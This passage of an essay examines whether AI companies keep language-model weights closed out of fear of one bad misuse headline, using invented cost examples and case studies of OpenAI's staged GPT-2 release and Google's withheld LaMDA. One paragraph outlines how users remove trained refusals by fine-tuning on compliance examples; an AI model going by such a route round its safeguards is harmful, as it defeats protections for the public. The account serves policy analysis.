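# Open release of language models and the fear of a single misuse story

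## The argument, step by step, with a worked example

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published large language models this way. Other companies, including Anthropic, offer closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's website, app or programming interface. A company that publishes weights gives up control over what people do with them. One argument holds that companies hesitate to do this because of publicity more than harm. They expect that somebody will eventually use the model for something ugly, that the press will name the company, and that the company will lose more from that one story than it gained by being open, so they keep the model closed.

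If companies do reason like this, the public's access to models depends less on how much damage a release would do than on how bad the worst headline would be. That headline can be far worse or far milder than the damage warrants.

### What a company gives up when it publishes weights

A language model converts text to numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Finding good weights is expensive, but copying the file that stores them is cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. People often call downloadable models "open source", but most developers keep back the training data and code, so outsiders can change the model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

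Publishing everything and publishing nothing are the two ends of a range, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides into six levels.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | Look for harm between steps | Stable Diffusion, at first |
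| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Watch use, limit it, revoke it | Midjourney |
| Programming interface | Requests sent by their own software | Track users, limit their requests, revoke access | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Very little | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | Very little | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The steps are less secure than they look in a table. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

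The important distinction is between using a model through a programming interface and downloading its weights. With hosted access, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can log it, filter it, block the account or switch the model off. Once a user has downloaded the weights, requests go to the user's own machine or a rented cloud service. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart. Two of them are that developers cannot monitor use and cannot withdraw access. The other three (wider access, easier customisation and the option of running the model locally) are the reasons people want open models.

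A developer also cannot reverse an open release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Websites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish their models, can take a file down, and that stops many casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can pass it on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. This gives an undecided company a reason to wait, whether or not it fears a news story about misuse.

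Safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse or block harmful requests, work less well once the model's weights are published. Filters that run on the developer's servers aren't included in the release. Trained refusals are included, but users can remove them by altering the weights. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, here on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this, but others have undone those protections with fewer than 100 training examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but it became far more accessible and popular within months, according to *These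 AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), from the US public radio station WYSU.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has five steps.

1. With enough users, somebody will probably put the model to a harmful use that makes the news.
2. Reporters and their readers will fix on that use and pass over the ordinary ones.
3. They will blame the developer, alongside the culprit or instead of the culprit.
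4. The developer's reputational loss, in trust, customers, staff, market value or political goodwill, will exceed what it gains from open release.
5. A developer that expects all this keeps the model closed.

None of these is absurd, and none is obviously true either.

Solaiman observes that more open and more widely deployed systems reach more people and so have a higher chance of harming someone. But download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates their cost at about $200,000. Moonshot, the Chinese company that published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, recommends at least 64 such chips to run it. Few people own this equipment, though they can rent it, and one person who has it can serve the model to thousands of others. A closed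 chatbot with a pleasant interface may well reach more people, including malicious ones, than a very large model with open weights.

Who should be blamed is even less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone has modified an open-weight model, and Solaiman cites a survey in which only about half of language-technology researchers thought professionals should be responsible for the misuse of systems they release. Tse and colleagues list as a danger of open release that developers can't trace a given misuse back to its source, since users can remove any watermark or label. For the same reason, reporters will often be unable to name the model behind a fraud or a fake video, and a harmful use that nobody can connect to a model produces no misuse story. Open release may therefore make harmful uses both more common and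 harder to blame on anyone. The premises assume an answer to how the press and the public assign blame, which is a question for surveys and experiments.

The last step holds only if the company cares about little besides expected gains and losses. Some developers treat openness as a principle and will accept losses for it. Others have reasons to stay closed that they would rather not make public. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reports that some large laboratories restricted access because of both competitive concerns and worries about misuse. A company with both motives will withhold its model, as the argument predicts, and its public statement will probably mention only misuse. A decision to withhold is therefore weak evidence that fear of a misuse story caused it.

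### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented for illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model.

Let N be the number of people who use a model and q the chance that any one of them causes a misuse story in a given year. The chance that a particular user causes none is 1 − q. If users act independently, the chance that nobody causes one is 1 − q multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one misuse story is whatever remains:

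P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose a model has 10 million users and each has a 1-in-10-million chance of causing a misuse story in a year. Each user is almost certainly harmless, but P, the chance of at least one story that year, is about 63.2%. If the story would cost the company $500 million in lost business and goodwill, the expected loss is about $316 million. Suppose also that the company itself would gain $200 million from open release. It would then expect a net loss of $116 million, so it withholds the model.

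With these amounts, the company should release whenever P is below 40%, which at the same q means fewer than about 5.1 million users. The result also depends on the assumption that incidents are independent. If they cluster, because one person posts instructions and fifty others follow them, the same total number of incidents is spread over fewer years, so P is lower. The calculation counts only the loss from the first story, because the fear of a single story rests on the idea that the first one does nearly all the damage. On these numbers the company should expect an average of one story a year, so if each cost another $500 million, the expected loss would be $500 million, well above $316 million.

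Suppose the same release would give users $2 billion in benefits and add only $10 million of expected harm to society. That $10 million is the marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. Society would gain about $1.99 billion, but the company still decides against the release. Even if the company's entire $316 million counted as a loss to society, the gain would be more than $1.6 billion. Counting all of it would overstate the loss, since many of the customers who left would go to a competitor.

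A misuse story can be likely even when the added harm is small, because the story doesn't have to involve any added harm. If a man plans an attack with the help of a downloaded model, and could have found the same instructions with a search engine, the marginal risk of that use is close to zero, but the story is just as good. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions from successive releases can add up to a large total, even where each looked acceptable by itself.

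### Closed models get bad press too

So far the example attributes the whole 63% to open release, but a closed model can also end up in a misuse story. Solaiman and colleagues cite cases in which people used popular chat interfaces to consult on terrorist attacks, and others in which early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard wrote malicious code. The proper comparison subtracts the chance of a misuse story under closed access, and counts only the benefit of openness beyond what the company would earn by selling access.

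Suppose the $200 million is already that extra benefit, and that monitoring and intact safeguards would halve each user's chance of causing a story. With the same 10 million users, the closed model has a 39% chance of a misuse story and an expected loss of about $197 million. Open release adds $119 million to the expected loss, which is less than the $200 million it brings in, so the company now releases the model openly. The decision changes because the first calculation left out the closed model's expected loss.

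The effect grows with popularity. At 100 million users, the open model is almost certain to produce at least one misuse story within the year. The closed model has a 99.3% chance of producing one, and the difference is worth about $3 million in expected loss. For a product that popular, the fear of one bad story favours closure only if the same story would cost an open developer more than a closed one. It might, but the arithmetic can't show whether it would. People could hold a company more responsible for having given up control, or less responsible because a stranger had altered the model.

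But a company can retire a hosted model after a bad year, while downloaded copies of an open model stay in circulation. If the yearly chance in the example held steady, the open model would have a 95% chance of at least one misuse story within three years. In practice, the yearly chance should fall as people move to newer models, though not to zero.

### When the same reasoning releases a dangerous model

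A company that fears headlines is cautious about embarrassing uses. It isn't necessarily cautious about enormous ones.

Ignoring small misuses, suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody uses a second model to cause $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $10 billion. The company's is far smaller, because it can't lose more than it has. If it goes bankrupt after losing $10 billion, its expected loss is 1% of that, or $100 million. It stands to gain $200 million by publishing the weights, so it publishes them.

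| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Company's gain from release | $200 million | $200 million |
| Company's expected loss | $316 million | $100 million |
| What the company does | Withholds | Releases |
| Users' gain | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected harm to society | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Users' gain minus harm | $1.99 billion | −$8 billion |

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the economists' term "judgment-proofness" for the condition of a firm whose assets would not cover its liabilities, and adds that the prospect of a government rescue caps the firm's losses in much the same way. Insurance doesn't automatically solve this. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that a harm may be too large for a company or its insurer to cover, and that AI companies will tend to spend too little on preventing harms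 that fall on others. Reputation does restrain developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it with legal and commercial pressure among the things that push leading companies to deploy their models safely, and observes that someone who stole the weights would face none of them. But reputation stops restraining a company once it has nothing left to lose, and the worst outcomes would do more harm than it takes to reach that point.

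A single formula covers both mistakes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a private laboratory that chooses its release policy to maximise

U = π − χJ

where π is its profit under that policy, J is the total harm that follows (with later harm discounted) and χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory itself bears. Commey speaks of a share, which suggests a number between zero and one. The fear of a single misuse story amounts to a claim that χ can be much larger. In the first example the company loses $316 million over $10 million of harm, so χ is about 32. In the second it is 0.01. A company with χ equal to one, and with all the benefits to users somehow in its accounts, would choose as society would.

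Commey gives commercial reasons, rather than reputation, for why a laboratory might withhold too much. Controlled access protects subscription revenue, usage data and customers' dependence on the product, and a company keeps those advantages whether or not withholding makes anyone safer. Companies may also release too much, to set a technical standard or to undercut a competitor's product, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Commey concludes that a laboratory's own ranking of its options is "a poor proxy" for society's. The two rankings also differ in the example with invented numbers, where reputation can lead a laboratory either to withhold too much or to release too much.

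### Harm to one company, or to openness

So far the loss has fallen on the company that made the decision. In another version of the argument, the damage falls on open release in general. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel state this version most clearly in their opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, where they warn that if the world handles open-weight models poorly, "one misuse could end openness altogether". They argue that the dangers may become clear only after a major incident, and that such an incident could turn the public against all open models, including those from careful developers.

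Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts more bluntly that the first small AI-assisted attack would bring a panicked ban, because governments dislike preparing for disasters and love reacting to them. Its example is an anthrax mailing that kills two people. This is a guess about politics, and the essay also gives a reason to doubt it. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than a hundred other companies had just signed a letter supporting open weights, and one small attack might not defeat such a coalition. Still, blame can plainly spread beyond a single firm. The headline of the WYSU report refers only to "these AI models" and doesn't name a company.

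The two versions predict different behaviour. A company can avoid a loss to its own name by staying closed, but staying closed does very little to prevent a loss to openness in general, because other companies go on releasing. Suppose five companies each publish a model like the first one above, and a misuse story about any of the five would bring a ban that costs each company $500 million. The chance of a story within the year is 99.3%, and it falls only to 98.2% if one company holds back. Holding back saves that company roughly $6 million in expected loss but gives up $200 million of benefit. Trout describes the same problem for the AI industry as a whole, where an "AI Three Mile Island" (after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant) would damage a reputation that all the companies share and none has enough reason to protect alone.

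So the fear for openness doesn't explain well why any particular company withholds a model, unless that company is so prominent that its release would be the one everybody remembers. It is a better argument for rules that bind all companies, and Özcan and colleagues use it that way. They want safeguards that are harder to remove, better preparation in exposed fields such as DNA synthesis, and shared standards that set stricter release conditions for more capable models. The Astral Codex Ten essay starts from nearly the same forecast but recommends leaving open weights alone for now, on the grounds that a campaign to restrict them in advance would fail and that their defenders deserve the chance to show that the small disaster never comes.

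## GPT-2 in 2019: a model withheld and then released in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory little known outside the field, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish most of it. This was unusual. Google had released its own language model, BERT, in full a few months earlier, and most researchers expected OpenAI to do the same. The case is an early and well-documented test of the argument about misuse stories, because OpenAI explained each step and had published the whole model by November.

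OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version had about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening sentence, it could continue with a page or so of plausible prose, but only about half its attempts on familiar topics came out well, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

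OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected other groups to reproduce the model, but believed that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what such models might do.

### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. In May it adopted a plan for a staged release and began to publish larger versions one at a time, while sharing the largest ones privately with selected partners. A staged release lets the developer stop before releasing a stronger model if people misuse a weaker one.

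| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model | OpenAI's grounds for releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many groups could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Useful applications, and no sign of malicious use |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | Only slightly more convincing than the previous version, and still no strong evidence of misuse |

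(OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

When OpenAI published the third version, which had 774 million parameters, it expected to release the full model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third version could change the plan. Neither did, and Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the final release on 5 November. Other developers had by then published larger models, so the last step probably added little risk, whatever the risk had been in February. OpenAI acknowledged the larger models and said that it had kept to the schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

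Some other developers also withheld their larger models. Hugging Face left the large version of GPT-2 out of a demonstration it built. The Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington, at first withheld the larger versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news so that researchers can learn to detect it. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

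### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI watched for signs of misuse and gave four university research groups access to the full model before releasing it to the public. Two groups studied how convincing and how dangerous its text was. The other two, at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, worked on bias and detection.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether they found news articles credible. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's ability. In later work, the Cornell team gave each version of the model a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version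 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model was about twice the size of the 774-million-parameter version but scored only 0.19 points higher, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model.

Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced synthetic propaganda for all four. OpenAI therefore knew when it published the full model that extremists could use it, but it had no evidence that any had done so.

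Detection didn't offer much protection. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but said this was not accurate enough to use on its own. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, because most text online comes from people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and that a detector caught 95% of those but also wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so most of the posts it flagged would be human-written. OpenAI published the detector anyway, and conceded that this would help people who wanted to evade it.

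By November 2019, OpenAI had seen people discuss GPT-2's usefulness for spam and phishing but had found no instance of misuse. It added that it could not be aware of every threat. This caveat is important because if experts with a purpose-built detector struggle to recognise GPT-2's writing, a spammer who used it would probably have gone unnoticed and unreported. Harm may therefore have occurred even though no major misuse story appeared.

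### Was OpenAI afraid of the headlines?

In the February announcement, OpenAI's staff wrote about deceptive, biased and abusive language "at scale" and the field's need to work out when to publish, but not about OpenAI's own reputation. They recalled that OpenAI had predicted in its charter, nearly a year earlier, that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. The factors they listed in May for the second release also left out reputation. They included how easily people could use each size of model, how soon others would reproduce it, any evidence of real-world use and the demand for beneficial uses.

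Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, gave much the same account five years later in his newsletter (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 375*). He is frank about the mistakes he thinks OpenAI made, and says the decision came from a feeling that GPT-2 might mark a real change in what AI could do.

OpenAI's behaviour fits rather badly with the theory that it withheld GPT-2 for fear of bad press. It let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement. BetaNews' *OpenAI's 'deepfakes for text', GPT2, may be too dangerous to be released* describes how the *Guardian* had the model continue the opening of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and make up quotations from politicians. A laboratory afraid of being linked to fake news would be unlikely to help a newspaper produce some. OpenAI may have thought a supervised demonstration was safer than a stranger's hoax, but that is a guess. Its silence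 about bad press doesn't prove much, since companies seldom admit to that fear. The conditions it set in August don't settle the matter either, because a developer worried about harm or headlines would have stopped the release if somebody had misused the 774-million version.

The critics of the time inferred a motive closer to the opposite. They thought OpenAI wanted the coverage.

### A model "too dangerous to release"

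Press coverage began immediately, before anyone had misused GPT-2. The day after the announcement, the *Independent* published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). TechRadar used nearly the same words in *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's post. Another headline was a warning to brace for the robot apocalypse. In August, when OpenAI had still found no malicious use, MIT Technology Review published *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), a title that uses the feared misuse to describe the product.

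None of these was a misuse story, because there was no misuse to report. They still linked a named developer to a harmful use in readers' minds, as a misuse story would. Refusing to publish had created the association that a company afraid of headlines would want to avoid.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively in the first two days. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could have no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. Howard disagreed that GPT-2 was nothing special. He acknowledged that it contained no important new algorithm, but every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by it, and he argued that showing something can be done is often the hard part. MIT Technology Review also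 reported that some researchers had dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had adopted a staged release himself, praised the intention but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### The case for release and the case against

Two essays in *The Gradient*, an online magazine about AI, set out the disagreement over the model itself. Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) divides dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout, but people who know about Photoshop are hard to fool with a doctored picture. Zhang concludes that society should restrict destructive technologies and publicise deceptive ones as widely as possible. He also thought GPT-2 was too clumsy to be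 of much use to a criminal. The sample OpenAI showcased, a news report about English-speaking unicorns, described the animals as having one horn and then four. He suggested that if OpenAI really believed the model was dangerous, it should commit to a release date and let the public prepare.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that text is different from pictures because people rely on it for nearly everything they tell each other. He worried less about long fake articles than about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Somebody had flooded an American regulator with comments in favour of ending net neutrality, but their nearly identical wording revealed that they were fake. A model like GPT-2 could write thousands of different comments at little cost, each short enough that its incoherence wouldn't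 show.

Zelikman and Zhang disagree about how much awareness helps. Readers who know that machines can write comments still can't tell which comments a machine wrote. They can distrust every comment, but Zelikman goes through the likely ways of living with such distrust and finds that each would do harm. Verifying every user would end anonymity, and listening only to trusted acquaintances would end open forums. OpenAI's poor detection results support him on this point. Zhang was more accurate about GPT-2 itself, which never became notorious as a tool of deception.

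They disagreed less about delay than their titles suggest. Zelikman expected somebody to reproduce GPT-2 within months, and conceded that large companies and governments, which had the most to gain from it, could easily afford to build their own version. He valued the delay because it gave lawmakers time and because he wanted the field to practise on a low-stakes case.

Howard estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000. OpenAI's previous model had taken one month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. A server with eight processors rented for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. He doubled that to allow for failed attempts. At that price, he thought, withholding the model would delay copies by only a couple of months and would mainly exclude small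 organisations. It would not stop a foreign government that wanted to sway an election, which he considered the most serious threat, and it would deprive the people resisting such a campaign of the best tool for doing so. But he was also reluctant to endorse releasing a dangerous tool with no warning, and he concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should publish the model.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objected more to how OpenAI handled the decision than to the decision itself. OpenAI had let journalists but not academics try the full model, and had listed dangers without rigorously assessing any of them. The EFF also rejected the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a software flaw keeps it secret until the manufacturer has fixed it, and then publishes.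 Nobody could fix society's vulnerability to fake news that way, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing. The EFF feared that other private laboratories would take the decision as permission to stop sharing their work.

OpenAI's staff defended the decision as a way to learn. Nick Cammarata, a researcher there, said he was sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built things with GPT-2, but that people who at first favoured release tended to soften as they thought about the risks. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create them because there were none. The May changes met some of the EFF's demands by giving selected outside researchers the full model and everyone else a path towards it. Clark later accepted part of the complaint about evidence, and thinks OpenAI should have run experiments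 on each misuse it named, as it did for fake news.

### Two copies, and two opposite decisions

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two outside attempts became public, and their makers, who had neither OpenAI's money nor its fame, also had to decide whether to release their models.

Connor Leahy, then a student and later a co-founder of the open-model group EleutherAI, trained a model the same size as GPT-2 in about a week on rented Google hardware. He decided not to publish it. OpenAI helped him measure its quality, and he reported in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019) that it was poor. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. The best published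 result before GPT-2 was 99.

Leahy thought his model was less dangerous than even the smallest version OpenAI had published, but he gave two reasons for withholding it. The first was that somebody might continue training from his weights and save much of the cost of building a better model. The second was that releasing it would undermine the message of caution he had come to support after long discussions with other people. This second reason concerned whether others would see him as consistent, and he had no particular fear of the press.

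Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of GPT-2 in late August. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being difficult to copy, and that GPT-2 was not. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code for Grover, collected their own set of web pages and used about $50,000 worth of computing time provided by Google. Their model came close to GPT-2 on most tests. They reasoned that since many others could do the same, withholding the weights would stop nobody, while publishing them would help people trying to detect machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success.

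Anyone could download a model comparable to the full GPT-2 more than two months before OpenAI published the original. No major misuse story followed the students' release either, and their names were not tied to a scandal.

### What refusing cost

The argument's first premise is that someone will eventually misuse an open model in a newsworthy way. Nobody is known to have done so with GPT-2 in 2019, but that is weak evidence about later models. GPT-2 was hard to use and not very good, so few people tried it, and few of those could have done much harm. Clark says that all the misuses OpenAI listed eventually happened, mostly with far better systems released much later, and that abuse grew when the tools became easy to use. He adds that OpenAI had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model, even though hardly anyone else had comparable skill or money.

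GPT-2 is stronger evidence on whether a developer can protect its reputation by staying closed. Clark recalls that people saw the release strategy as "weird marketing for a trinket", as a betrayal of academic norms and of the "open" in OpenAI's name, or as the work of young people who didn't understand the world. Any company considering an open release should count that kind of damage to its reputation as a downside of withholding. In the invented example above, the company kept its model closed to avoid a net loss of $116 million. If keeping it closed would have cost $150 million in goodwill, publishing would have been cheaper.

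Nobody has measured what OpenAI lost, and it may have gained overall. The announcement made it famous and impressed the public. The ridicule came mostly from researchers, but OpenAI needed to hire researchers, and its February post ended by inviting them to apply. The suspicion has also lasted. When Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, the AI news site The Decoder recalled that the industry had scoffed at the GPT-2 announcement, though it thought the thousands of software flaws Mythos had found were real evidence for the new case. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was not persuaded. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), he noted that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement now worked at Anthropic and accused them of repeating one routine for seven years, "scare, hype, release". Withholding a model on weak evidence may make it harder for a developer to be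 believed when it has good evidence.

Withholding GPT-2 may even have backfired. Clark suspects that fewer groups would have copied it if OpenAI had published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He also estimates that a model costing perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019 would have cost about $500 in 2024, too little for any laboratory's release policy to keep it scarce.

OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through a programming interface, and did not publish the weights of another large language model until 2025. No misuse story about GPT-2 had led it to stop publishing weights, so if fear of such a story played a part, it was fear of a future one.

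## Google's LaMDA and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022: opposite decisions

In December 2022 Google's leaders told staff that they were holding back the chatbot LaMDA partly out of concern for the company's reputation. Google had built LaMDA before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The public knew LaMDA mainly because a Google engineer had declared it sentient, a claim most experts dismissed.

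At a company-wide meeting, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had "had LaMDA for a while". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, cited the company's size and the "reputational risk" of a chatbot that gives convincing but wrong answers, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. The business magazine Entrepreneur quoted Dean as saying that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup". CNBC broke the story, and other outlets relayed it.

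Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explains that a start-up has little to lose, but people who saw a Google chatbot make mistakes might begin to doubt Google's other products. The most obvious of these was search, which had billions of users. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told Fortune (2023) that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine". Microsoft had less to fear because it made its money largely from workplace software.

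Google gave the public limited access to LaMDA from August 2022 through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which confined users to structured scenarios. Google search already used some of the underlying technology.

Noam Shazeer, who had worked on LaMDA, gave the explanation some independent support when he told the venture-capital firm a16z that he left to found a start-up because there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". But Google also had a commercial reason to hesitate. It sells advertising beside lists of links, and a chatbot that answers in a paragraph gives people fewer reasons to click. Both reasons may have been true, though reputation was probably the easier one to give anxious employees.

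### Wrong answers rather than misuse

The decision concerned a chatbot that Google would host under its own name. Dean and Pichai mostly feared that it would give false answers to ordinary questions from ordinary users. Dean also mentioned bias, toxicity and safety, but a misuse story involves someone who sets out to do harm. The nearest precedent was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations in 2016 and expressed sympathy for Hitler within 24 hours, after users goaded it.

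Part of this reasoning also applies to open weights. If one public failure can damage trust in unrelated products, it can do so whether the model is hosted or downloaded. Google would be blamed less directly for an open model's mistakes than for its own chatbot's, because an open model usually reaches the public inside another company's product, under that company's name. But Google could withdraw a hosted chatbot after a bad story, as it later withdrew its Gemma model from a public tool, while it couldn't recall weights that people had downloaded.

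Google didn't apply its caution to all weights. In the second quarter of 2022, it published UL2, a 20-billion-parameter language model, for anyone to download, according to Tay's *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*. *UL2 20B* (Tay and Dehghani, 2022) publicised the model on Google's research blog two months before the staff meeting. Given a single example to follow, UL2 scored higher than LaMDA at summarising news articles, although LaMDA had nearly seven times as many parameters. UL2 may still have been a poor chatbot, since summarising doesn't test conversation. Google released it as files for researchers, without a chat window in which the public could produce embarrassing screenshots. Google seems to have worried more about the size of the audience and the prominence of its name than about losing control of the weights.

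### How ChatGPT changed Google's position

Google's caution did not last long. According to a *New York Times* article republished by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, Pichai declared a "code red", and by January 2023 Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. The *Times*, which had seen an internal slide presentation, also reported that Google had set up a fast-track review called the Green Lane and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, commented that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase".

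The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. Google still prioritized factual accuracy in the planned search demonstration. For other products it set a lower standard, aiming to reduce hateful or false output rather than prevent it entirely.

Withholding LaMDA became a greater business risk in those weeks because ChatGPT looked like the first serious threat in decades to Google's search business, which was worth $149 billion. LaMDA itself had not become any safer. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* suggested that releasing a chatbot would also become less risky, since ChatGPT would draw the early criticism and teach people to be sceptical of chatbots' answers. Google's next announcement gave little support to that prediction.

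### The Bard advertisement

Google introduced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023. In a promotional video, someone asked Bard which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. One of its answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken the first one in 2004.

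Reuters spotted the mistake, and on the Wednesday Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value. Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that its shares fell by as much as 9% during the day. This was very nearly what Dean had warned about. The headline of Bove's (2023) Fortune article, *A robot's $100 billion error*, attributed the whole loss to the chatbot.

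Alphabet's shares probably fell for more than one reason. Google's presentation that morning failed to impress investors and didn't explain when or how Bard would become part of search. A day earlier, Microsoft had announced that a version of Bing with ChatGPT's features was already available, and Microsoft's shares rose by about 3% on the day Alphabet's fell. Alphabet had also just had a disappointing quarter because advertisers were spending less. Its shares had gained 15% since the start of the year, so even at the day's low they were nearly 5% above where they had begun January.

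Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion loss the error caused. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought that Google had been slow to put AI into search and had made the mistake because it was rushing to catch up. If he was right, investors were mostly reacting to signs that Google was behind Microsoft, and the earlier delay caused some of the loss. A fall in market value also reflects investors' estimate of future profits, which may recover, and doesn't show that people trusted Google search any less.

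ChatGPT constantly made the same kind of error, but OpenAI had suffered nothing comparable. This fits Dean's contrast between Google and a small start-up, though OpenAI had no publicly traded shares to fall.

Google did not withdraw Bard. A spokesperson said the error showed why rigorous testing was important, and the company began a programme with outside testers that week. Mollman (2023) reported that employees were questioning Pichai in early March about the company's plans after the "demoralizing" demonstration. Google answered that Bard was not search. If the public accepted that, Bard's mistakes would do less harm to the reputation of search, which Google most wanted to protect.

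### Why EleutherAI published its model

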